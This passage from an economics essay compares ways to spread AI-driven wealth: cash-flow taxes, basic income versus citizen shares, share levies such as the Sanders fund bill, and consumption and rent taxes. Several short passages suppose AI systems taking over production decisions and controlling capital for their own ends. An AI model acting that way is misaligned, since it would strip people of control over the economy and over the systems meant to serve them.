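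The tax gives the state a better price than the stock market would. Through the tax, the state gets a 30% stake for $30. On the market, the same stake costs about $41 once investors know that the machine will bring in $150, because the share price already includes the rent. *The Right Tax at the Right Time* (Kleinbard 2016) points out that someone who buys shares late earns only a normal return, however profitable the company is.

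Ordinary profits taxes fall short of this partnership, partly because companies usually deduct the cost of a machine gradually. If the company deducts $20 a year for five years, its tax savings still add up to $30, but at an interest rate of 10% they are worth only about $23 on the day it buys the machine. The state then takes 30% of the proceeds after contributing about 23% of the cost. Morrow compares the state to a new partner in a law firm, who cannot get a share of the profits just by promising to bear a share of future losses and has to pay in capital as well.

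Losses cause another problem because a start-up with no profits has no tax bill for them to reduce. Unless the state sends it money, its owners bear the whole loss if it fails. Kleinbard adds that the tax rate has to be flat, because if it rises with income, the state takes a larger share of large gains than it bears of losses.

Brown also assumed that companies could not deduct interest. If they can, the state pays for its own share of the machine and also covers part of what the owner pays to borrow the rest. Kleinbard cites 2005 estimates by the Congressional Budget Office that the effective tax rate on a new corporate investment in the United States was 36.1% if the company raised the money from shareholders and minus 6.4% if it borrowed. The state could therefore take a large part of the return on an investment funded by shareholders while subsidizing an identical one funded by debt.

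A flat tax on wealth also makes the state a "silent proportional partner", according to *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation* (2026), because the bill rises and falls with the market value of the assets. But the state contributes nothing when the owner invests, and its share grows every year. After 35 years of a 2% tax, an owner who sold shares to pay it would have about half the shares she would have had without the tax.

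Even a perfect cash-flow tax does not give the government most of the rights an owner has. Morrow notes that the government does not choose the investments and has no vote on how companies use them. A shareholder who dislikes a company's decisions can sell her shares and invest elsewhere, but the government has to stay in an investment as long as the company does. Managers have a legal (fiduciary) duty to look after their investors' interests, but not the government's. A company may therefore lawfully sell an asset in whichever year gives the government the least.

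A tax stake is also easy to give away. If a new government cut the rate from 30% to 20% after companies had made their investments, private owners would gain a third of the public's stake without paying for it. To give away a third of a public fund, the government would have to hand over shares, and voters would probably notice that more easily.

### The same incomes with different owners

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare these claims in a model economy that produces goods with human thinking, AI software and physical capital, including computers and robots. If AI becomes able to do every essential task, they expect nearly all income to go to physical capital in the long run, because software is quick to copy and the hardware to run it will be scarce. For the same reason, they expect a tax on the use of AI models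 to lose its effect over time, while a tax on capital would keep working.

In the model, a UBI funded by a capital tax can produce the same incomes as UBC, but only UBC changes who owns the capital. A 100% tax on capital income, paid out equally, would give everyone the same income as an equal division of all the shares. Under the tax, a few people would still own all the machines, though they would earn no more from them than anyone else.

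The two schemes also diverge as the economy grows. Suppose the town's machines come to earn $6 million a year. People with shares now receive $24,000 each, without any change in the law. A UBI fixed at $12,000 does not grow, and the town could pay for it with a tax of only 20%. The UBI keeps pace only if the law ties it to capital income. Growiec and colleagues predict that owners would lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than their own income, and would have reason to evade the tax, move capital abroad or misstate its value. They call this speculative, but owners would have a lot of money at stake every year. UBC also has a weakness: the model's result holds only if people cannot sell or accumulate the shares they receive.

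The model doesn't show which scheme would harm investment more. Growiec and colleagues deliberately left people's preferences and market structure unspecified, and assumed that capital keeps accumulating.

Growiec and colleagues also write that a UBI alone is neutral for inequality, but that depends on the measure. If two people have incomes of $20,000 and $100,000, and each receives another $20,000 without anyone being taxed, they remain $80,000 apart. The variance of their incomes, which measures how far incomes lie from the average, therefore doesn't change. But the poorer person's income rises from a third of the average to half of it, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.33 to 0.25. Growiec and colleagues concede in a footnote that the Gini would change slightly. Their formulas, however, divide each person's income by the average, and the variance of those ratios also falls, from 0.44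 to 0.25. Since a real UBI needs funding, they are right that its effect depends mostly on whom the government taxes.

### Whether people could defend a payment once nobody needs their work

Imas also raised a more serious worry, that the government might stop paying. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states have served their citizens largely because they depended on them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Governments that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and those that wanted motivated soldiers had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

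AI could remove each of these constraints. If machines produced most output, most tax revenue would come from the companies that owned them. With automated surveillance and weapons, a government could put down protests more easily and would not need soldiers' consent. Elections might continue, but a government could ignore voters at less risk to itself.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to leave most of their people poor. A government that gets its income from oil gains little by educating its citizens, because it does not need to tax what they earn. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose their incentive to invest in people for the same reason.

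The record of oil states is more mixed than the comparison suggests. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, overstates the case when it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog contrast Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

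Oil revenue therefore does not determine how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers shape their policies in response to the threats they see to their own position. If so, Oman's example is not very reassuring, because a ruler with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from the public.

Institutions that exist before the money arrives offer more hope. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, uses a formal model to show that leaders who already depend on resource revenue have little incentive to accept new limits on their power, so countries that set limits beforehand are in a better position. Norway was a long-established democracy when oil companies began drilling off its coast in the 1960s. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, report that Norway now taxes oil at 78% and puts the money into a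 public fund. They want governments to spread capital and skills before advanced AI arrives, because by the time people need a UBI they may be too weak to demand one. People who did get one would live on it "hoping the payments aren't reduced". *Position* likewise urges governments to pass its tax while they still have a reason to.

Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour employers do not value highly, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. Rich taxpayers fund these payments partly because they expect to be punished if they don't. When one of them cheats, the others' taxes pay for the courts that force him to contribute. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would prevent such an arrangement from lasting indefinitely.

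Pensions and disability benefits show that a person can keep a payment for decades without doing any work in return, but they are weaker evidence about a society in which nobody's work is needed. Most pensioners used to work, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Anyone can have an accident or a disabled child, so taxpayers who fund disability benefits are also insuring themselves. The owners of an automated economy would have much less reason to expect ever to need a basic income. Every government that pays these benefits today also depends on millions of people to work, pay tax and enforce the law.

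### Whether a share is safer than a benefit

Shares are safer than a cash benefit from ordinary political risks. A payment that is not indexed to inflation loses value every year the legislature does nothing, whereas a government has to act to take shares away. Shares would also offer some protection if companies run by AI bid up the price of land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. A fixed payment would then buy less, while shareholders would receive part of what those companies earned.

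Another advantage of personal shares is that they can make the government depend on citizens for its income. With a UBI funded by a capital tax, the government collects money from a few companies and hands it to everyone else, much as an oil state does. Public funds put it in a similar position. Huang and Manning warn that citizens who only receive money from the state become its clients. If citizens owned much of the capital themselves, the government could raise money by taxing their dividends, and would then have more reason to keep their consent. This advantage depends on the government taxing dividends rather than taxing companies before they pay them.

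A legal title to capital would protect people little better than a benefit if the government no longer needed anyone's consent. Shares are entries in a register and have value only while courts and police enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property even when they relied on people far more than an automated state would. They also think people might stay rich, from capital or a UBI, while AI systems took over more and more of the decisions about what to produce. Shareholders' votes would then have less influence, even if nobody took their shares away.

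A small shareholder's best protection may be that rich people own the same shares. A government that cancelled ordinary shares would alarm every large investor in the country, and those investors would have the money and lawyers to resist. This protection weakens if the state issues a special class of share that people cannot sell, as Growiec and colleagues recommend, because a later government could cancel those shares without touching anyone else's.

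## Acquiring the shares

Almost every valuable share already has an owner. A state that wants shares for a public fund or for people's own accounts can buy them, accept them as gifts, or collect them through a share levy, a tax that a company pays by handing over or issuing its own shares. Buying is slow, and the gifts offered so far are small. A levy can work much faster but faces more legal and political resistance.

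### A levy on AI companies, paid once

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced on June 18, would give a public fund half of every large AI company. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, making 200 in all, rather than hand over 50 existing ones. If the company is worth $100 billion, each old share would fall in value from $1 billion to $500 million. The company would pay no cash and keep all its equipment, so the existing shareholders would bear the cost. Rich households own most of the shares, so they would bear most of it.

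The Senate bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), these would include Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the fund would take half of the AI part only. The two parts could not own or lend to each other, or share directors. Amazon, for example, would have 90 days to move its AI data centres into a separate company, although large corporate break-ups often take a year or more.

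The president would appoint seven commissioners to manage the fund, choosing from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. The Senate would have to approve them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and put as many directors as possible on each company's board. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the shareholders' expense. Each year Congress could draw 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs, for direct payments to people or for services such as health care and housing.

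The company would have to issue new shares of every class, so a founder could not keep control through special shares with extra votes. A founder with 60% of the votes would be left with 30%, and the commission would have 50%. The commission could then block any decision that needs a majority and win any vote with the support of one small shareholder.

The levy would work within months, and the fund would pay nothing for its half.

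Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company that later issued shares to investors or staff would have to issue an equal number to the fund. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of which the fund already owns, raises $10 billion for a data centre by selling new shares. It must give the fund another $10 billion of shares. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is now worth $110 billion, divided as follows:

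| Owner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $50 billion | $55 billion |
| Old private shareholders | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| New investors | – | $10 billion |

The old shareholders have lost $5 billion. They break even only if the data centre is worth $20 billion, twice its cost. The state contributes nothing to that cost here, whereas under Brown's cash-flow tax it would have paid half in return for half the proceeds.

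An established company could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting its profits. Half of those profits already belong to the fund, so the public would pay its share of the investment. A young company with no profits and little to borrow against could do neither. It would also owe the 50% levy once its AI receipts passed $200 million. Its founders and early backers would bear the whole loss if it failed but keep only half of the company if it succeeded.

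### A levy every year

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a slower levy in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. His American Equity Fund would tax large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and distribute dollars and shares to adult citizens. Santens's *How Do We Pay for Universal Basic Income* proposes a yearly levy of 1.5% on every company, listed or unlisted, with more than $100 million in revenue or value.

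Suppose a company issues new shares each year equal to a fraction d of those it already has. The total grows by a factor of 1 + d every year, while the number of shares in private hands stays the same. If the public never sells, its stake after n years is

1 − 1/(1 + d)ⁿ.

| Years | Sanders (50% once) | Altman's rate (2.5% a year) | Santens's rate (1.5% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 1% |
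| 10 | 50% | 22% | 14% |
| 20 | 50% | 39% | 26% |
| 30 | 50% | 52% | 36% |

The public would own half of each company after 28 years at Altman's rate and after 47 years at Santens's. The slow pace gives investors time to adjust but also gives later legislatures many chances to stop the levy.

Neither proposal is designed to keep the shares in public hands. Under Altman's, the public stake would reach 39% after 20 years only if citizens kept the shares they received. Santens's fund would sell 1/250th of its new shares each trading day, so that none remained at the end of the year, and pay out the proceeds in equal monthly amounts over the following year. The 26% stake would therefore never build up. Private investors would own all the shares at the end of each year, although Santens writes that his levy "makes every American a shareholder". His plan is in effect a wealth tax that pays for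 a basic income. He rejects a permanent fund because he fears that a president could use the state's votes and board seats to reward friends and punish enemies.

Shareholders would pay in proportion to what they own, and everyone would receive the same amount. A person gains if her shares are worth less than the value of the covered companies divided by the number of recipients. On Santens's figures, this threshold is about $292,000, roughly the value of the shares in a retirement account of nearly $500,000 with 60% in shares. Raising the rate would not change the threshold, because the cost and the payment would rise together.

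Santens calls the levy inescapable, since a billionaire's shares lose value wherever he lives. That is true of shareholders, but companies can reduce what they owe. Altman himself saw that the levy would give them a reason to pay cash out to their owners instead of reinvesting it, because payouts lower the value on which they pay the levy. A yearly levy also takes part of the normal return. If a company's shares earn 5% a year, a 1.5% levy takes 30% of that return, even if the company earns no rent. Albrecht's objection to capital taxes, that people save less and wages fall, therefore applies to the levy too.

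Selling the shares may be harder than Santens suggests. His fund would sell about $1.44 trillion of stock a year, which he argues the market could absorb because companies bought back a record $1.1 trillion of their own shares in 2025. But most of the roughly 35,000 companies his plan would cover are not publicly traded, so the fund could not sell a little of their stock every day. It would have to find buyers, who usually want a discount for a small stake in a private firm.

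### A slice of each new listing

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, would put a percentage of the shares from every company's first public stock sale into a Commons Capital Depository (*A 'simple policy' to make a universal basic income a reality*, World Economic Forum, 2016). Dividends from those shares would pay for a universal basic dividend. He argues that society helps to build every company's capital and should therefore own part of it. Since nobody can calculate how much society contributed, he would leave the percentage to a political decision.

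Founders, employees and early investors would bear the cost, because they would own less of the company when it listed. Later investors would know about the public's stake before they bought. The levy is easy to administer, since the listing puts a price on the shares and creates a market for them.

The drawback is that the levy doesn't apply to companies that have already listed. If it took 10% of each newly listed company's shares, and companies that listed over the next 20 years made up 30% of the market's value, the public would own 3% of the market. Start-ups could also avoid the levy by staying private, as more of them already do, or by selling themselves to a company that listed before the levy began. A later version, *Every company should contribute 10% of shares for a Universal Basic Dividend*, on the website of Varoufakis's Italian party, MERA25, applies the levy to all companies.

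Taking a stake in each newly listed company could still be valuable if a government started just before a few very large listings. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reported in June that three companies were preparing to list at more than a trillion dollars each. At those valuations, 10% of all three companies would have been worth over $300 billion.

### Buying shares with public revenue

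Norway buys shares through a public fund that invests only abroad. The fund receives the oil tax and the income from the state's own stakes in oil and gas fields. It received its first deposit in 1996. It now owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and is worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian. More than half of that value came from investment returns.

Buying shares does not expropriate anyone, since the sellers agree to the price. The cost falls on taxpayers or on people who would have benefited from other government spending. Norway could afford to buy shares because it had far more oil income than it needed. The American federal government has run a deficit every year since 2001, so it would have to raise taxes, cut spending or borrow. Borrowing makes money only if the shares earn more than the interest on the debt, and taxpayers have to cover any shortfall.

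Buying is also slow for a country without oil. If listed companies were worth twice the national income and the government spent 1% of national income on shares each year, it would buy 0.5% of the market a year. After 20 years it would own about 10%, or somewhat more if it reinvested its dividends. Like Kleinbard's late buyers, the public would then earn only a normal return, because the best time to buy shares in AI companies would have been before investors knew how valuable they would become.

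### Gifts from companies

An AI company can also sign a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. The clause commits the company to donate part of its profits if they ever exceed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's output. That is over a trillion dollars a year, far more than any company has ever earned. Signing costs almost nothing today, which makes it easier for a company to agree. But the clause pays nothing until profits reach the threshold, and then it pays cash, not shares. By that time the company would have a strong financial reason to look for a way out of it.

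OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which it published in April and described as early and exploratory. The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens. As The Decoder noted, OpenAI left open how to finance the fund.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the American government a 5% stake. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) based the stake's value on the company's $852 billion valuation. That is about $125 of shares per American. OpenAI would donate the shares through a public fund, and its existing shareholders would bear the cost. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI and owns 26% of it, so the parties would have to settle what votes the government's shares carried. OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give similar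 stakes, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would.

A gift avoids the legal problems of a levy and can happen as soon as the two sides agree. But the donor chooses the amount, and companies that give nothing gain an advantage over those that do. A company may also expect something in return, which is especially worrying when the government decides whether that company can release its products.

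### Whether a levy is expropriation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that Sanders's plan would violate this rule. If the courts agreed, the government would have to buy the shares, at great expense, instead of collecting them through a levy.

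Supporters reply that the levy is a tax, and that governments do not compensate people for taxes. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The case is good evidence that a tax need not be in cash, but weaker support for a levy that takes half the ownership of a business and half the votes.

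Maryland also did not have to follow a rule that binds Congress. The Constitution requires Congress to apportion any "direct tax" so that each state's share of the revenue matches its share of the population. If two states had equal populations but one had ten times as much taxable stock, applying Sanders's 50% rate there would require a rate of 500% in the other, which is impossible. Brooks and Gamage, in *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, consider it uncertain whether the Supreme Court would count a wealth tax as direct, and advise Congress on how to draft one given that uncertainty.

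Sanders's bill describes the levy as an excise on AI activity, and Congress does not have to apportion excises. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on corporate profits as an excise on doing business as a corporation. But a company above the threshold would owe half its shares whether it had $300 million of AI receipts or $300 billion, so a court might well treat the levy as a tax on property. A yearly levy at a low rate looks more like an ordinary tax, although it too depends on the company's value.

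There is also a moral objection. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* reports a point from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the state already owned or controlled. The bill's answer, much like Santens's case for a basic income, is that AI is a public resource because companies built it from everyone's work. This is a reasonable argument for making the companies pay something, but it does not justify a figure of 50%. Many of the people who wrote the training material are also not American and would get nothing from the fund. The case for the levy is stronger if it rests on the size of the rents and the danger of concentrated power, since neither depends on who wrote the training material.

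### How companies could avoid it

The threshold in Sanders's bill creates a large penalty for growing past it. An AI company with $199 million of receipts owes nothing, and one with $201 million owes half its shares. If the company is worth $10 billion, an extra $2 million of sales costs its owners $5 billion. They would have good reason to turn customers away or sell part of the business. Splitting the company into subsidiaries would not help, because the bill combines the receipts of companies under common control. Santens's levy has a much smaller jump. A company that reached his threshold of $100 million in value would owe $1.5 million of shares that year. Sanders could reduce the problem by making the rate rise gradually with receipts.

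Critics told The Center Square that companies might also leave the country. Under the bill, a foreign company that took over an American AI company would count as American if the American company's former shareholders owned more than half of it. It would also count if its managers ran it mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income were there. The bill makes an exception for companies that do substantial business in their new home country.

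These rules would make it hard for an existing company to escape the levy by changing its address. They would do less to stop founders from starting their next company in London or Singapore. Altman suggested deciding whether a company owes the levy by the share of its revenue that comes from America, which would remove much of the reason to move. The government would then need a way to make a foreign company issue shares, such as barring it from the American market if it refused.

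### Depending on one industry

Bernie Sanders's Senate office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, all of it in AI and robotics. If those companies lost half their value, so would the fund. The fund would own half of each company and so would bear half of any fall in its value, although the office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. People who had come to rely on the payments would feel that loss, even though the government would have paid nothing for the shares and the bill forbids using the fund for bailouts.

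A fund meant to protect people from automation should arguably own shares in AI companies. If AI replaces most workers, those shares should do well just when people need the income most. If AI disappoints, the fund shrinks, but people still have their jobs. This works only if AI companies keep the gains from automation. Competition among them could drive down their prices, and the profits might go instead to businesses that use AI, or to owners of land and energy. A levy on all large companies, as Altman and Santens propose, would cover more of these possibilities.

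### The state as regulator and shareholder

A government that owns part of a company has a financial interest in how it regulates that company. DeHaven says of the federal government and AI companies: "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them." Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) gives the example that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether it limited the release of an OpenAI model. The offer of a stake became public only days after Washington had delayed such a release.

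The American government already has this problem on a smaller scale. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 deals, worth $27 billion in total, in which federal agencies have taken stakes in companies since January 2025.

Sanders wants the stake to give the public control. He told reporters that he wanted the public to be able to stop AI developments that would harm it, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. However, a safety rule that lowered AI companies' share prices would also lower everyone's payment. Voters who received a cheque each year might press the commissioners to oppose such a rule, so public ownership could make strict regulation harder to pass.

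The American Action Forum also objects that the same commission would own half of every competing AI company and give all its directors the same goals. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but this seems hard to enforce. The Forum goes too far when it says that common ownership is generally illegal. Index funds legally own stakes in most large American competitors, and the law instead restricts one person from sitting on the boards of two rivals. But an index fund rarely owns more than a tenth of a company, and it does not appoint half the board.

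Norway mostly avoids these conflicts by owning small stakes in thousands of foreign companies that it does not regulate. An American fund could accept non-voting shares or pass its shares on to citizens. Either would reduce the state's conflict of interest, but also take away the power over AI companies that Sanders wants the public to have.

### Companies that pay no dividends

Sanders expects the companies' dividends to cover the yearly payout, though he admits that many AI companies do not make a profit. A 5% payout from a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion a year. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, half of it to private shareholders. American listed companies as a whole pay out little more than 1% of their value in dividends. Young companies usually pay none, because they need the cash to grow.

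The alternative is to sell some shares, which Roll Call reported the fund could not do. The bill's wording is narrower. It prohibits payouts that would require a sale, which seems to leave the commissioners free to sell for other reasons. If dividends fell short, Congress could pay out less than 5%. The commissioners could also use their votes to push for higher dividends, but this would leave the companies with less to invest.

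Selling would not necessarily make the public poorer. If a company pays no dividend and its share price rises by 8% in a year, a fund that then sells 5% of its shares still has a holding worth more than it was at the start of the year. But the public would lose votes. A fund that began with half of a company and sold 5% of its remaining shares every year would own about 18% of the company after 20 years.

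## Working out how much can be paid, and from what

A fund that has to last can pay out only a small fraction of its value each year. At a payout rate of 5%, Sanders's $7 trillion fund would distribute $350 billion a year. That is about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans, or roughly one month of a $12,000 annual guarantee.

Paying everyone the full $12,000 would cost about $4.1 trillion a year before taxes took any of it back. At a payout rate of 5%, this would need a fund of about $82 trillion. That is more than two and a half times American GDP, which was running at about $31 trillion a year in late 2025, and about 45% of American households' net worth, which was about $180 trillion. A more cautious payout rate of 3% would raise the fund needed to $136 trillion.

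### How long a fund would take to grow

If a fund grows at a yearly rate g after its payouts, the number of years it needs to get from $7 trillion to $82 trillion is

ln(82 / 7) / ln(1 + g).

The return on the shares has to cover both the payout and the fund's growth. A fund that pays out 5% a year and still grows by 10% needs a return of about 15%.

| Growth after payouts | Return the shares must earn | Years to reach $82 trillion |
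|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 124 |
| 5% | 10% | 50 |
| 10% | 15% | 26 |
| 20% | 25% | 13 |

American shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation over the long run. At that rate, the full guarantee is more than a century away. The faster rows require AI companies to beat that return by a wide margin for decades. Until then, payments would rise slowly. With 10% growth, each person would get about $2,700 a year after ten years.

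These figures assume steady returns, a constant population and no further shares for the fund. They also take the $7 trillion at face value, although investors would probably pay less for AI companies once a levy looked likely. Most importantly, they hold the guarantee at $12,000. If it rose by 4% a year to keep up with incomes, a fund growing at 10% would need 44 years instead of 26.

The public would own only half of each company, so an $82 trillion fund implies AI companies worth $164 trillion. If GDP grew by 4% a year, their value would be about twice GDP after 26 years, or about three times GDP after 13. By comparison, the total wealth of American households is now nearly six times GDP. Such valuations are hard to imagine unless AI takes over much of the economy.

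Paying only adults would cut the yearly cost to about $3.2 trillion and the fund needed to about $64 trillion. Taxing the payment back from people with other income would save more. In Chang and colleagues' model, the net cost of a basic income was about a quarter of the gross cost. At that ratio, about $20 trillion would be enough, which the fund would reach in 11 years at 10% growth. But this saving shrinks as people lose their earnings. In the town where five people owned all the machines, a negative income tax cost 95% as much as a universal payment.

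### Taxing consumption as wages shrink

A government that does not want to wait for a fund can pay the guarantee from taxes, but today's taxes fall mostly on labour. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out which taxes could replace them. They first calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. With ε at 0.5, the most a wage tax can raise is 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income, 26% when it receives 70%, and less than 10% when it receives 90%. American governments now collect about 25% of GDP from all taxes. If the capital share rose above about 70%, wage taxes alone could no longer pay for the present government, even at a rate of nearly 90%. At a capital share of 90%, they could not even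 pay for the guarantee, which costs about 13% of GDP.

Korinek and Lockwood would turn first to consumption taxes, because people pay them when they spend, regardless of where the money came from. A 25% tax added to shop prices reduces what a person can buy by a fifth. It has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth, so owners of capital still pay it when nobody earns a wage.

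A steady consumption tax also leaves the reward for saving unchanged. Suppose a woman has $100 and can earn 5% a year on it. With the 25% tax, she can buy $80 of goods today or $84 in a year, so she still gains 5% by waiting. A 20% tax on income from capital would reduce her gain to 4% a year, and after 30 years she would have a quarter less than without that tax. This is why Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes to taxes on the normal return. A consumption tax also largely avoids Albrecht's objection that capital taxes reduce saving and lower wages.

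A consumption tax would need a high rate to fund the guarantee. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a rate of 37.5% could replace every existing American tax. By the same method, the $12,000 guarantee alone would need a rate of about 20%. But if shops passed the tax on in full, $12,000 would then buy only what $10,000 bought before. To keep its value, the guarantee would have to rise to $15,000 and the tax to about 25%, on top of the taxes that fund everything else.

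In an economy with no labour, ever higher consumption taxes and equal grants could make everyone's consumption nearly equal without discouraging investment. Real governments would reach a limit sooner, because people would evade the tax or make more things at home. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing some goods more heavily than others to reduce these responses. If the government still could not raise enough, Korinek and Lockwood would accept some tax on the normal return on capital, even though it reduces saving.

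Consumption taxes have a serious drawback for a scheme meant to spread ownership. An owner who lives modestly and reinvests her profits pays almost no tax while her holdings grow. The tax can therefore equalize what people buy while leaving the same few owners in control of the machines.

### Taxing rent instead of the normal return

A tax on rent does less harm to the economy than a tax on all profit because it does not stop worthwhile investments. Suppose investors will build a $100 million data centre only if they expect to get back at least $110 million after tax. They expect one project to bring in $130 million and another to bring in $112 million. A 50% tax on all profit would leave them $115 million from the first and $106 million from the second, so they would build only the first, and the state would collect $15 million. A 75% tax on rent alone, which here is anything above $110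 million, would leave them $115 million and $110.5 million. They would build both, and the state would collect $16.5 million.

Korinek and Lockwood list possible sources of rent in an AI economy, including land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, deposits of rare minerals, datasets that nobody can copy, and monopoly profits. Rent is hard to identify because a very profitable company may be the one success among twenty risky investments, and its profit has to make up for the other nineteen. Separating rent from the normal return would be more worthwhile in an automated economy, because capital would receive much more than the third of output it receives today.

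The same reasoning applies to taxes on AI. Korinek and Lockwood would apply an ordinary sales tax to AI services that people buy for their own use, but exempt businesses that use AI to produce something else. They treat taxes on robots and computing hardware as taxes on capital, which would discourage investment as long as people still do most of the consuming.

### When taxes on capital take over

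Consumption taxes stop working if little of what the economy produces goes to human consumption. AI companies might reinvest nearly everything they earn, and their few owners might already consume as much as they want. AI systems might also come to control the capital and use it for their own ends. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that in either case the government would have to tax the capital directly, including its normal return.

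They compare the AI-owned capital to a growing tree. Each year the government harvests a fraction for people to consume and leaves the rest to grow, so taking more now leaves less for later. In their simplest model, the best fraction equals the rate at which people discount the future. They put that rate at about 4% a year. The harvest is a tax on the whole stock of capital, not just the year's profit, so it works much like a fund's payout rate. A 4% harvest would pay the $12,000 guarantee once the stock reached about $102 trillion.

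The best rate depends on how willing people are to wait. It rises to about 11% if they strongly prefer steady consumption and AI capital produces a net 20% a year, because people in the future will be much richer anyway. The model also assumes that the government can still tax an entity that owns all the capital, which is one of the assumptions Zvi Mowshowitz disputed.

### Public shares as insurance

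Nobody knows when or whether AI will replace most labour, so Korinek and Lockwood want governments to acquire shares in AI companies before wages fall. These shares would protect the treasury as well as workers, because they should rise in value when wage-tax revenue falls. A state that already owns shares can also collect the income from them without reducing anyone's incentive to invest.

The size of a publicly owned fund limits how much lost tax revenue it can replace. Suppose a government collects $4 trillion a year from taxes on wages and owns a $7 trillion fund that pays out 5% a year. If automation cuts wages by a quarter, the government loses about $1 trillion a year. The fund would have to grow nearly fourfold for the increase in its payout to cover that loss.

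How the state gets the shares also matters. In theory, a surprise levy on existing capital does less damage than a yearly tax on the normal return, because owners cannot undo investments they have already made. Korinek and Lockwood set such a levy aside because it looks like expropriation and investors would expect the government to repeat it. Both objections also apply to a one-time share levy.

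### Amodei's proposal

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, but gave no tax rates or amounts. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would presumably be one of those companies. He would start with better data on job losses and incentives for employers to keep their staff. He would introduce a basic income only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, and he named universal capital accounts as another possibility. On a policy page with the same title, Anthropic adds sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing to the list and says it is less certain about the right answers in this scenario.

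The amount available to pay out would depend heavily on the choice of tax. American owners pay capital gains tax only when they sell, and the law cancels the tax on gains they still hold when they die, so a founder who keeps her shares for life never pays it. A corporate tax would apply to her company's profits every year, but it needs a wide enough base. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Amodei has also suggested a 3% levy on revenue from AI models. It would raise $30 billion from $1 trillion of revenue, or about $88 per American. For the levy to pay everyone $12,000 a year, AI companies would need annual revenue of $136 trillion, more than four times the GDP of the United States.

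### How much of AI's profits the public would need

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, sets out a condition for paying a basic income from AI profits. The government can afford the payment if

public share × (1 − cost share) × AI capital income ≥ cost of the payment,

with AI capital income and the cost both measured as fractions of GDP. The public share is the part of AI's income that the state actually collects, through taxes, ownership or fees. The cost share covers computing, energy, safety work and compliance.

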